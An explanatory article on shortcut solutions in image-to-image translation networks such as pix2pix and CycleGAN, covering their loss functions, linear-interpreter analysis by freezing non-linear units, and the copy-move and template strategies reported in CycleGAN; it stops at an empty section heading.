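# Shortcut solutions in image-to-image translation networks

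## Image-to-image translation and what counts as a shortcut

Image-to-image translation converts an image into a corresponding image of another kind. A network may turn a landscape photograph into a picture in the style of Monet, an aerial photograph into a street map, or a photograph of a building's front into a label map, a flat diagram with one colour for windows, another for doors and so on. Medical researchers use the same methods to predict a CT scan from an MRI scan.

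The designers of such a network want it to learn a particular input-output rule, called the intended mapping. Training only lowers a loss, a number that measures some property of the network's outputs, and more than one rule can lower it. Researchers have found translation networks that reached a low loss by moving pieces of the input around, drawing stock shapes, or hiding data in the output image. A shortcut is a rule that does well in training but goes wrong on inputs people care about. It is hard to tell whether a given network has learned one, because the task often requires copying from the input.

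### Training with and without matched pairs

For some tasks, each training image comes with the correct output. Pix2pix, the system Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) present in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, depends on this paired training. For the aerial-photo task, they collected 1,096 training images from Google Maps, in and around New York City, each with the map of the same area. For building fronts, they had 400 photographs with matching label maps.

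Nobody can photograph the scenes Monet painted as he saw them. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) therefore trained CycleGAN, their system for unpaired data, on 6,853 landscape photographs and a little over a thousand Monet paintings, with no photograph matched to any painting. They concede that for some tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, the desired output "is not even well-defined".

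### What each loss rewards and what it misses

Write x for an input image, y for the true output where one exists, G for the generator (the network that makes images) and E for an average over the training images. The simplest loss for paired data is the L1 loss:

L1(G) = E[ ‖y − G(x)‖₁ ]

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two images, pixel by pixel. A low L1 loss means that each pixel of the output is close to its true value. But the loss treats each pixel separately, so when the input allows several outputs, the best guess for a pixel is the median of its plausible values. For example, a label map can mark a bus without giving its colour, and the L1-trained network of Isola and colleagues painted the bus grey. Uncertain edges blur for the same reason. *Improving Image-to-Image Translation via a Rectified Flow Reformulation* (Iizuka, Okamoto and Fukui,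 2026) describes the same collapse towards a mean or median in current networks. The L1 loss does not measure whether the pixels together make a believable picture.

The adversarial loss addresses exactly that. It brings in a second network, the discriminator D, which assigns each image a score between 0 and 1, high for images it classifies as real:

L_adv(G, D) = E[ log D(y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(x))) ]

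Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, which falls as D gives its images higher scores. A generator and discriminator trained against each other make up a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Grey buses and blurred edges now raise the generator's loss, because the discriminator can use them to detect generated images.

In this formula, the real images y appear in one term and the inputs x in the other, and nothing ties a particular x to a particular y. A generator can therefore score well by producing a realistic image that doesn't match its input. Isola and colleagues trained a network with this loss alone to turn label maps of streets into photographs, and it produced nearly the same photograph for every label map.

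Their remedy was to show the discriminator the input as well:

L_cond(G, D) = E[ log D(x, y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x, G(x))) ]

This conditional adversarial loss rewards an output that forms a believable pair with its input, so a sharp photograph of a different street can now score badly. It requires paired data and penalises only mismatches that the discriminator has learned to detect.

To compare the losses, Isola and colleagues ran a separate labelling network over the generated street photographs and measured the fraction of pixels whose labels matched the original label map. The plain adversarial loss alone scored 0.22, L1 alone 0.42 and the conditional adversarial loss alone 0.57. L1 and the conditional loss together scored 0.66, compared with 0.80 for real photographs. L1 and the plain adversarial loss together scored 0.64, so comparing each output with its true answer can by itself supply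 most of the correspondence between input and output.

Unpaired training has no true answer to compare with. CycleGAN substitutes a second generator, F, that translates in the opposite direction, and adds a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[ ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ ] + E[ ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ ]

A photograph translated into a painting and back should match the original, and so should a painting translated into a photograph and back. The cycle-consistency loss rewards translations that can be undone, whether or not they are correct. For example, G could label trees as buildings and buildings as trees, and F could reverse the swap. The round trip would then be perfect, and the discriminators would have little to penalise as long as the label maps looked ordinary. Zhu and colleagues saw this swap in their results. They also found that CycleGAN often turned daytime paintings into sunset photographs,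 a mapping that may satisfy both losses equally well.

For the sunsets they added an identity loss:

L_id(G, F) = E[ ‖G(y) − y‖₁ ] + E[ ‖F(x) − x‖₁ ]

Here each generator receives an image already of the kind it should produce and is penalized for any change, which discourages needless changes of tint. Zhu and colleagues thought that correcting the swapped labels might require some weak form of human labelling.

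The cycle-consistency loss can also be too strict. A line drawing of a boot should not keep the boot's colour, but reconstructing the original image requires that colour. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) points out that the drawing must therefore encode the colour in some form, perhaps imperceptibly.

### How pix2pix and CycleGAN are built

The training objective of pix2pix is the conditional adversarial loss plus 100 times the L1 loss. Its generator is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it again. Skip connections join each layer on the way down to its mirror image on the way up, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The design relies on input and output having much in common, as when a black-and-white photograph and its coloured version have edges in the same places. When Isola and colleagues removed the skip connections,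 the labelling score on street scenes fell from 0.55 to 0.29. They write that a U-Net lets information "shortcut across the network", but they are referring to wiring that the designers added on purpose, not a rule that the network learned.

The discriminator in pix2pix scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averages the results, although the whole image measures 256 by 256. In effect, it treats pixels more than a patch apart as independent. This was a reasonable choice, since a discriminator that covered the full image gave worse results (0.42 against 0.66). But the patch discriminator can accept a texture repeated across a large picture, or a layout that makes no sense as a whole, if every patch looks right. In pix2pix, the L1 loss also compares the whole output with the true image, whereas CycleGAN uses the same patch discriminator but has no true image for comparison.

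CycleGAN's objective adds its two adversarial losses, one for each direction, to ten times the cycle-consistency loss. Its generators have no U-Net skips. They do contain instance normalisation, a layer that Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, introduced for turning photographs into paintings quickly. A network holds an image internally as a stack of channels, each of them a grid of numbers that responds to some feature. For every value v in a channel, instance normalisation computes

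(v − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the one image in hand, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The older method, batch normalisation, pools the mean and variance over a whole batch of training images and usually freezes them afterwards. Instance normalisation computes them afresh for each image, in use as well as in training. Ulyanov and colleagues wanted it to strip out the contrast of the photograph, because the contrast of the finished picture should come from the painting style.

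Every pixel contributes to μ and σ², so a side effect of normalisation is that a change in one corner of the image alters the normalised values everywhere else. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* that the normalisation layers carry global information through CycleGAN, and that some of the long-range behaviour they found there would be impossible without these layers.

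Much of this work now uses diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. In translation, the input image guides them as they remove the noise. *A Review on Generative AI for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes them as the dominant approach for general image-to-image tasks, but the change is uneven. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a systematic review of 160 studies of synthetic medical images, GANs appear in 119 and diffusion models in 28.

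### Defining a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, defining a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as use in the real world. The paper is mainly about classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category, and it arrives at the definition by narrowing down the rules a network could learn. Most possible rules fail even on the training data. Some succeed there but fail on new examples of the same sort, because they have merely fitted the training examples. Shortcuts are the rules that pass both tests but stop working when the data change in a systematic way.

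Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to sort these images correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. No number of additional images made in the same way can show which feature the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position. They add that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations.

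Translation networks need a slightly different definition of a shortcut. In the star-and-moon case, every training image has a correct label, and a rule that gets those labels wrong does not count as a solution. In unpaired translation, the training objective does not include correct outputs, so the CycleGAN that swaps trees and buildings can satisfy its losses while translating even its training images incorrectly. A shortcut in a translation network is a learned rule that satisfies the training objective but departs from the intended mapping on inputs that matter. Those inputs may be unusual, as Geirhos and colleagues had in mind, or ordinary.

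Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to discriminative learning, in which a network can rely on any single feature that separates the categories, without representing what a whole object looks like. An image generator has to produce every pixel, which might make it less prone to shortcuts than a classifier. But in a GAN the training signal comes partly from a discriminator, which is itself a classifier, and that signal doesn't penalize the generator for errors the discriminator fails to detect.

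Test scores are a poor guide here too. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CycleGAN without the cycle-consistency loss to turn street photographs into label maps. It produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it labelled 53 per cent of the pixels correctly, compared with 58 per cent for the full system. Presumably one map fits all the street scenes tolerably because they have similar layouts, with road below and buildings at the sides. The difference was clearer when accuracy was averaged over the categories, at 11 per cent without the loss and 22 per cent for the full system.

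### Strategies and shortcuts

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues looked inside trained CycleGANs and reported two "strategies": copy-move, which builds texture from pixels taken elsewhere in the input, and template creation, which draws a whole stock shape when a few pixels trigger it. They did not call either one a shortcut. A strategy is a way the network produces its output, and a researcher can identify it by examining how the network treats a single image. Calling it a shortcut adds the claim that it gives the wrong output where the intended mapping would give the right one.

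Copying the input is appropriate in some translation tasks and a failure in others. Translation is supposed to keep the subject's structure, and *TraceTrans* (2025), a paper on predicting the results of surgery, includes this requirement in its definition of the task. When a summer view of Yosemite becomes a winter view, the cliffs should stay in the same place, so a network that copies their structure is doing its job. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* shows a zebra-to-horse generator that left its input almost unchanged after 3 of its 200 rounds of training and had begun to turn yellow grass green by round 10, so near-copying was a sensible starting point. In a dog-to-cat task, copying is a failure because the animal's shape has to change, and Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN made only minimal changes to the input. Even so, "shortcut" may be the wrong word for this failure. They suspected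 that the generator's architecture was poorly suited to changing shapes. If so, the network was unable to meet its objective, whereas a shortcut is an easy way of meeting it.

Another of their failures is closer to a shortcut. Their horse-to-zebra network failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse, and its training images contained no riders. The rule it had learned worked well enough for wild horses but failed when the input changed, which is the pattern Geirhos and colleagues describe. One could reasonably object that any network will do badly on kinds of input missing from its training data, and that this is a gap in the data. Under the definition above, whether the failure counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designers meant the mapping to cover ridden horses.

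The practical test for a shortcut is to change the input and see whether the output changes as the intended mapping requires. For example, if one window in a photograph of a building is bricked up, the correct label map loses one rectangle and is otherwise unchanged. If the network draws windows from a stock shape but the rectangle disappears with the window, the stock shape is only its way of drawing rectangles. If the rectangle stays because a nearby edge still triggers it, the network has a shortcut.

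Paintings are harder to test this way. If someone replaces the sky in a photograph and the brushwork on the fields below changes in the output, there is no correct painting to compare the result with, and a human painter might well have changed the fields too.

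## How a trained network can be read as a matrix

Even without a correct painting to compare with, researchers can work out which pixels of the photograph went into each part of the painting that the network produced. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues do this by replacing the network, for one input image at a time, with a linear system that gives the same output. They call this system a linear interpreter.

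In a linear system of this kind, every output value is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If x is the input image written out as one long column of numbers, and y the output image written the same way, then

y = Fx + r

The filter matrix F holds the weights and the residual r holds the constants. (This F is a matrix and has nothing to do with CycleGAN's second generator, which goes by the same letter.)

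### Freezing the network's decisions

Most parts of a convolutional network are linear already. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring values and adds constants called biases, and nearly all the numbers that training adjusts belong to such layers. Between them sit a few kinds of non-linear unit, whose behaviour depends on the image:

- A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any one image, this is the same as multiplying by a fixed mask of ones and zeros.
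- Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small group. For any one image, it picks a fixed position in each group.
- Instance normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel. For any one image, these are two fixed numbers per channel.

Call the image under study x₀. The method runs x₀ through the network and then holds every mask, pooling choice, mean and standard deviation at the value it took for x₀, whatever image comes next. Only weighted sums and constants remain, and a chain of those collapses into one matrix and one column of constants:

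y = F(x₀) x + r(x₀)

Both F and r depend on x₀, because the frozen decisions do. If x₀ itself goes into the frozen system, the result is exactly the network's own output. For a network with two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, biases b₁ and b₂, and a ReLU mask M between them,

F = W₂ M W₁ and r = W₂ M b₁ + b₂

In a deeper network, F is the product of all the masked weight matrices. The residual is the sum of every layer's biases, each multiplied by the masked weight matrices of any later layers.

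### A two-layer example

Take an "image" of two pixels, x₀ = (3, 1), and a network with three hidden units and two output pixels. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

W₁ = [1 −1; 1 1; −1 2], b₁ = (0, −1, 0)

W₂ = [1 1 0; 0 1 2], b₂ = (0, 1)

The first layer gives 3 − 1 = 2, 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 and −3 + 2 = −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the mask is (1, 1, 0) and the hidden values are (2, 3, 0). The output is (2 + 3, 3 + 0 + 1) = (5, 4).

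Freezing the mask and multiplying the matrices gives

F = [2 0; 1 1], r = (−1, 0)

This reproduces the output: 2·3 + 0·1 − 1 = 5 and 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In F, the second input pixel has zero weight in the first output pixel. This is not obvious from the network's weights because both active hidden units use the second input pixel, and their contributions to the first output pixel cancel.

If the first input pixel is raised to 3.1, the mask stays the same, and the network and its frozen copy both give (5.2, 4.1). With the input (1, 3), however, the first hidden unit switches off and the third switches on. The network then gives (3, 14), while the frozen copy, still using the old mask, gives (1, 4). The matrix for this new image is [1 1; −1 5], so brightening the first input pixel now darkens the second output pixel.

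### Running the network and its frozen copy together

Freezing began as a way to study super-resolution networks, which enlarge small images. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Multigrid Backprojection Super-Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, recorded how much each non-linear unit scaled its input on a first run, then applied those factors on later runs. The 2019 paper avoids this recording by attaching an extra layer, the LinearScope, to every non-linear unit.

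Networks can process several images side by side as a batch. With LinearScopes in place, the first image in the batch is x₀ and the second is a probe, x₁, which the researcher chooses freely. Where an ordinary unit would compute h(x₀), the LinearScope computes

[y₀, y₁] = [h(x₀), A(x₀) x₁ + c(x₀)]

Here x₀ and x₁ are the values that reach the unit from the two images. The first half is the ordinary unit, so the network's output for x₀ doesn't change. The second half applies the A and c just computed for x₀ to the probe, x₁. For a ReLU, A is the mask and c is zero. In instance normalisation, A divides by the standard deviation found for x₀, and c accounts for the mean. The only firm requirement is that the two halves agree when the probe equals x₀. The LinearScope uses each A and c immediately and then discards them, so it doesn't need to store activations.

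Navarrete Michelini and colleagues estimate that such a store would take up 90 GB for CycleGAN and 4,147 GB for EDSR, a large super-resolution network. Because reading from disk is far slower than reading from a graphics card's memory, they estimate a speed-up of between 2 and 10,000 times. They probably meant megabytes, not gigabytes. The standard CycleGAN generator produces roughly 23 million ReLU values for a 256 by 256 image, or about 90 megabytes at four bytes each. A graphics card can easily hold that, so the speed-up for CycleGAN would be much smaller than they claim. The LinearScope is still convenient because it also lets a researcher run the frozen copy backwards, which the next steps require.

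### Rows, columns and the residual

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so F has almost 39 billion entries and would take about 155 GB to store. Storing all of F is unnecessary, because suitable probes return it piece by piece.

An all-black probe, with every value zero, returns r. A probe with a single value set to 1 and the rest at zero returns r plus one column of F, and subtracting r leaves that column. In the example above, the probe (1, 0) gives (1, 1). Subtracting r = (−1, 0) leaves (2, 1), the first column of F.

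Rows come from automatic differentiation, the routine in deep-learning software that calculates how a result changes with each number that went into it. Training depends on this routine, so it is always at hand. Applied to one output value of the frozen copy, it returns the derivative with respect to every value of the probe. Because the frozen copy is linear, these derivatives are the weights in one row of F. More generally, for any image y₂ of the same size as the output,

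Fᵀ y₂ = ∇(y₁ · y₂)

where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns exchanged, and ∇ takes the derivative with respect to the probe x₁. Setting one value of y₂ to 1 and the rest to 0 picks out a row.

A row of F gives the weight of every input pixel in one output pixel. A column gives the effect of one input pixel on the entire output. Each colour channel of a pixel has its own row or column. Rows and columns have as many values as an image, so they can be displayed as images.

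If a network returned its input unchanged, F would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each row would appear as a single dot at the pixel's own position. A slight blur would spread the dot over neighboring pixels. In copy-move, a row also has strong weights at a distant place in the photograph, and in template creation a column covers a whole shape in the output.

Columns also show how much a network adapts to its input. Bicubic interpolation, a standard method of enlarging images, has the same column pattern everywhere. EDSR's columns follow the edges and textures of the picture so closely that, according to Navarrete Michelini and colleagues, a viewer can guess a column's location just by looking at it.

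F is less informative when most of the output comes from r. In image classifiers, the residual supplied most of the score, from 78.5 per cent in AlexNet to 95.0 per cent in DenseNet-161, averaged over 100 photographs. Residuals were small in super-resolution networks and larger in CycleGAN. Even a large residual can still depend on the image, because the masks depend on x₀ and determine which biases reach the output.

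### Finding the strongest patterns

With 196,608 rows and as many columns, looking at them one by one is slow. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, summarises F as a list of paired patterns. Each pair consists of an input pattern v and an output pattern u, both scaled to length one, and a number σ, the singular value, such that

Fv = σu and Fᵀu = σv

Feeding in v produces u, σ times as strong. The whole output for an image x is

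y = r + σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The dot products measure how much of each input pattern the image contains. Patterns with large singular values pass through strongly, while those with values near zero disappear. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call the patterns eigen-inputs and eigen-outputs. Their text gives the relation between them as u = σFv, which puts σ on the wrong side, but their algorithm uses the correct form.

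That algorithm, the power method, finds the strongest pair without writing out F:

1. Start with an image v of random noise.
2. Run v through the frozen copy and subtract r, which gives Fv.
3. Send the result backwards by automatic differentiation, which gives FᵀFv.
4. Rescale this to length one, and repeat from step 2 with it as the new v.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each input pattern by the square of that pattern's singular value, so the strongest pattern gradually dominates. In the two-pixel example, starting from (1, 0), the first round gives Fv = (2, 1) and FᵀFv = (5, 1), which rescales to (0.981, 0.196). The second round gives (0.974, 0.225) and an estimate of 2.287 for σ. The exact values are (0.973, 0.230) and 2.288. Subtracting σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from F and running the method again gives the next pair.

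For a classic upscaler that treats every location alike, the patterns are waves that span the whole image. EDSR's strongest input patterns were fine ripples in one small area, and the matching output patterns were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a nose.

### Freezing compared with a Taylor expansion

The usual way to approximate a network f by a linear system is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces each curve with its tangent:

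f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀)

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output value with respect to each input value. The Taylor expansion and the frozen system both match the network's output at x₀, but they treat non-linear units differently. When a unit h receives a value z, freezing, as the 2018 paper defines it, multiplies z by the gain h(z)/z, while the Taylor expansion multiplies z by the slope h′(z) and adds a constant to make up the difference.

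For a ReLU, the gain and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when it is negative. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs, the gain at z = 2 is 0.48 but the slope is only 0.07. The frozen unit still passes on about half of its input, although a small change in that input would barely alter the real unit's output.

F therefore equals the Jacobian if all the non-linear units are ReLUs, max-pooling layers or other functions whose straight pieces all lie on lines through the origin, provided that x₀ does not fall exactly on a point where one of them switches. A function that cuts large values off at a fixed ceiling does not qualify, because on its flat part the slope is 0 and the gain is not. Batch normalisation makes no difference here as long as its statistics stay fixed after training. Instance normalisation does make a difference, because its statistics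 change with the image. For a channel with n values, standard deviation s and normalised values ŷ, and leaving out the small constant ε, the derivative of the i-th normalised value with respect to the j-th original value is

(1/s)(δᵢⱼ − 1/n − ŷᵢŷⱼ/n)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Freezing keeps only the first term. In a large channel, the other two are tiny for any single pair of pixels, but they link every pixel to every other.

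A channel with only two values, 1 and 3, is an extreme case. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If the first value rises from 1 to 2, the frozen layer's output for it rises from −1 to 0. The real layer recomputes its statistics and again returns −1 and 1. It does this for any two values with the larger one second, so its Jacobian here is zero.

CycleGAN uses instance normalisation throughout, so its F is not its Jacobian. F describes how the network computed its output for x₀, but it may not correctly predict the effect of even a small edit to x₀.

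Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found the same distinction in networks that predict text. He froze their normalisation, gating and attention weights and multiplied the resulting matrix by the input. This reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, whereas multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not. Golden notes that the match holds only for the exact input used to compute the matrix, not for nearby inputs.

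### Related methods for image networks

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) eliminates the residual by removing every additive constant from networks that denoise photographs. With ReLUs and no biases, r is zero and the output is exactly the Jacobian times the input. Each row of the Jacobian then contains all the weights needed to compute one output pixel from the input pixels.

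In these denoisers, the weights in each row of the matrix summed to one, so each output pixel was a weighted average of input pixels, although some weights were negative. The averages covered wider areas as the noise increased, but they stopped at edges in the image. Most singular values were close to zero, and the others had nearly identical input and output patterns. In effect, the network kept the part of the image that fitted a small set of patterns and discarded the rest.

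Mohan and colleagues also found that, in ordinary denoisers with biases, the residual was small at noise levels covered by training. Beyond those levels, the residual grew sharply and performance collapsed. A growing residual might be a useful warning sign in translation networks too, but denoising results are not enough to show this.

Transformers, which combine distant parts of an image through attention, do not fit this bias-free recipe. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, leave the inside of the network alone. They normalise the brightness and contrast of the whole input, run any network on it, and then restore the original brightness and contrast. Scaling the input now scales the output by the same factor, and for any function with this property, Euler's theorem gives

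f(x) = J(x)x

wherever the derivative exists. This makes the rows of the true Jacobian exact recipes, with no frozen statistics. The method suits denoising, where a brighter input should give a brighter output. It would suit many translation tasks badly, since the label map of a building should not change colour when the photograph gets brighter.

Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, avoid a single linear system altogether. An attribution map scores each input pixel by its influence on a result. They argue that plain derivatives serve poorly for this because of saturation: an edge may matter a great deal to the output even though making it slightly stronger would change almost nothing. Their method starts from a blurred copy of the input and sharpens it gradually, adding up the derivatives along the way. If γ(α) is the partly sharpened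 image, running from fully blurred at α = 0 to the original at α = 1, the score of pixel i is

LAMᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂D(f(γ(α)))/∂γ(α)ᵢ] · [∂γ(α)ᵢ/∂α] dα

D measures the edges and texture in one small patch of the output, so the map explains why detail appears there, not how bright each pixel is. The scores add up to the difference in D between the original and the blurred input. Because the method uses true derivatives, it includes effects that pass through normalisation statistics. But its result depends on the starting image, and Gu and Dong found that a black image worked poorly.

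They applied the maps to 48 super-resolution networks and 150 difficult images. Networks that drew on a wider range of pixels generally reconstructed the image better, with correlations above 0.8. But EDSR and another network, RRDBNet, had the same accuracy (20.96 decibels), although RRDBNet scored 13.4 on the index of range and EDSR only 3.0. Some networks used pixels from far away and still produced the wrong texture. We therefore cannot tell from long-range links in a map or a matrix whether the network used the distant pixels well.

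The power method has since reached diffusion models. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, estimate the product of the Jacobian and a pattern v by running the denoiser twice:

Jv ≈ [f(x + δv) − f(x)] / δ

Here δ is the size of the nudge. Treating the Jacobian as roughly symmetric avoids the need to run the network backwards. Across three models trained on the same photographs, those that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, which are used here in place of singular values. Average denoising error did not distinguish the models. These measurements apply to one denoising step at a time. A diffusion model takes many steps to produce an image, so tracing the full path from input photograph to finished picture would require combining the measurements across steps.

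### Limits of the frozen matrix

Matching the network's output at x₀ is a weak test of an explanation, because a system with F = 0 and r equal to the output image would pass while revealing nothing about the network. The argument for the linear interpreter is that it is built from the network's own weights and the way its nonlinear layers acted on x₀. Freezing different quantities would give a different F.

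Each matrix also describes what the network does to only one image. Mohan and colleagues call their readings "very local", because small changes to the input can flip ReLUs and produce a new matrix. *Discovering shared interpretable operations in image compression autoencoders (2026)* tries to overcome this by averaging Jacobians over many images, in networks that compress and restore them. The averaged filters responded mainly to vertical and horizontal structure and to colour, and they looked similar in models trained with different settings. Averaging shows what a network does on most images, so it would probably hide copying from a different spot in each photograph, which is the behaviour of interest here.

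Frozen statistics cause a more specific difficulty for CycleGAN. Each channel's mean is a constant in the frozen copy, so F leaves out the influence that distant pixels have on one another through normalisation. Any link in F between distant pixels must run through the convolutions. The frozen statistics can only strengthen or weaken such a link and help decide which ReLUs are on. This is hard to reconcile with the argument of Navarrete Michelini and colleagues that instance normalisation makes the longest links possible.

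Navarrete Michelini and colleagues did not test whether their visualisations help people predict a model's failures. They write that this needs further research, and they cite earlier work showing that such images can mislead because they are visually appealing. Someone who finds a suspicious row in F still has to edit the distant pixels it points to, run the real network again, and check whether the output changes as the row predicts.

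## Copying and template making in CycleGAN

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues applied the linear interpreter to three CycleGAN generators that Zhu and colleagues had trained and released. Two of them turn photographs into paintings, one in the style of Van Gogh and the other in the style of ukiyo-e, a tradition of Japanese woodblock prints. Zhu and colleagues trained the Van Gogh model on 401 of the painter's later works. The third generator, the photo-to-label model, turns photographs of building fronts into label maps.

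They computed every row and column of F for sample photographs and built a viewer that displays the row and column for the pixel the user selects. Their account of CycleGAN describes what they saw in such displays and gives no counts or measurements.

In most parts of an image, F resembled that of a super-resolution network. The strong weights lay near the diagonal, so each output pixel depended mainly on the input pixels around its own position. Where the content hardly changed, a row shrank to a single dot. But CycleGAN's rows and columns covered wider areas, and many also had strong weights far from the diagonal.

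### Texture from elsewhere in the photograph

In the ukiyo-e example, the row for one output pixel had two clusters of strong weights, one around the pixel's own position and the other in the upper part of the photograph. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues report that, within a single image, CycleGAN consistently used the same area to pass information to all the other pixels. They concluded that the network uses a strategy they named copy-move, in which it takes texture from one fixed place and mixes it with the local pixels to give the whole picture a consistent texture.

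Image forensics also uses "copy-move" for a forgery in which someone copies part of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph, often to hide an object. A forensic tool can look for the two nearly identical regions. CycleGAN's copy-move blends distant pixels with local ones, so its output may contain no matching regions.

Columns in the two painting models mostly showed texture and colour. They did not follow the outlines of objects, and a viewer could not easily tell which part of the photograph a column belonged to. At one point in their appendix, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues take distant weights in the columns as evidence that an output pixel draws on other regions, but by their own definitions the rows show this. They saw distant weights in both, so the mix-up does not affect their conclusion.

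### Windows from single pixels

In the photo-to-label model, each column linked one input pixel to a whole segment of the label map, such as a window box, and had no peak at the pixel's own position. The boxes seemed to turn on and off from one pixel to the next. The pixels linked to a box usually lay on a corner or edge in the photograph. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues called this template creation.

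The rows looked like Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides. A Gabor filter responds strongly to edges parallel to its stripes. In the flat blue background of the label map, the network largely ignored the input or spread faint weights over a wide area. They interpreted the whole matrix as a detection system in which blue means the network has found nothing and a box means it has found a window, a door or an eave.

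They had also expected to find templates in image classifiers, where a row of F might have resembled the object the network was recognising, but it did not. They suggest that CycleGAN can make templates for building fronts because a coloured box is so simple.

They call the corner and edge pixels "triggers", which is a stronger claim than a column can support. A column describes the frozen copy of the network, in which every ReLU is fixed on or off. If the column contains a window box, brightening that input pixel would strengthen or weaken the box in the frozen copy. The real network might still draw the box without that pixel, because dozens of other pixels around the window may have similar columns.

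### Four rules with the same output

A strip of four pixels is enough to show how these strategies differ, and why the output image alone may not reveal them. Suppose that the input is (4, 0, 4, 4) and that four networks have the following rules:

- **Identity.** Each output pixel equals the input pixel at the same position.
- **Copy-move.** The third output pixel is y₃ = 0.7x₃ + 0.3x₁, and the others are unchanged.
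- **Template.** The output is x₃ times the fixed shape (1, 0, 1, 1).
- **Constant.** F is zero and the residual r is (4, 0, 4, 4).

The first three have no residual. All four networks produce (4, 0, 4, 4), so nobody could tell them apart from this one result. Changing a pixel separates them:

| Rule | F | Output if the third pixel rises to 5 | Output if the first pixel rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
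| Identity | [1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0; 0 0 1 0; 0 0 0 1] | (4, 0, 5, 4) | (5, 0, 4, 4) |
| Copy-move | [1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0; 0.3 0 0.7 0; 0 0 0 1] | (4, 0, 4.7, 4) | (5, 0, 4.3, 4) |
| Template | [0 0 1 0; 0 0 0 0; 0 0 1 0; 0 0 1 0] | (5, 0, 5, 5) | (4, 0, 4, 4) |
| Constant | [0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0] | (4, 0, 4, 4) | (4, 0, 4, 4) |

Raising the third pixel gives four different outputs. Raising the first does not distinguish the template from the constant rule, since neither uses that pixel. An editing test therefore has to change a pixel that distinguishes the rules, and F helps choose it. The flat blue background of a label map is close to the constant rule in one part of the picture, while some networks ignore the input everywhere.

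The example also shows a gap in the copy-move finding. Suppose the first two pixels hold a stripe, with the values 4 and 0. If the third output pixel receives 0.3x₁ and the fourth receives 0.3x₂, they gain 1.2 and 0, and the stripe has moved. If both receive 0.3x₁, both gain 1.2, and the result is an even tint. To copy texture, the weights have to change from one output pixel to the next. A picture of a single row cannot show whether they do. Knowing that many rows use the same area is not enough either, because the weights inside that area could be the same in every row. Comparing the rows of neighbouring output pixels would show whether the weights change.

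### The strongest patterns and the residual

The singular value decomposition of F is another way to examine both strategies. For the template rule above, only one pair of patterns has a non-zero singular value (√3). The input pattern is the third pixel alone, and the output pattern is the fixed shape. If a network draws stock shapes, they should therefore appear among its output patterns.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found something similar. In the photo-to-label model, the sixth output pattern showed a window box. In the ukiyo-e model, the sixth output pattern showed a new texture in an area that was empty in the photograph. The matching input patterns contained fine ripples, as they do in super-resolution.

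The leading patterns also covered larger areas than those of EDSR, the super-resolution network, and a single output pattern often included several objects. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues think the distant weights in F probably explain the larger areas. EDSR's patterns emphasised curves and edges, whereas those of the Van Gogh model captured some of the painter's colours and textures.

The paper doesn't report how much larger CycleGAN's residuals were than those of the super-resolution networks. Some of the difference may come from the architecture. EDSR has no normalisation layers, while CycleGAN has them throughout. Each one subtracts a mean that the frozen copy treats as a constant, and these constants all end up in the residual. So a larger residual is not by itself a sign that CycleGAN ignores its input.

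### Does instance normalisation explain the distant links?

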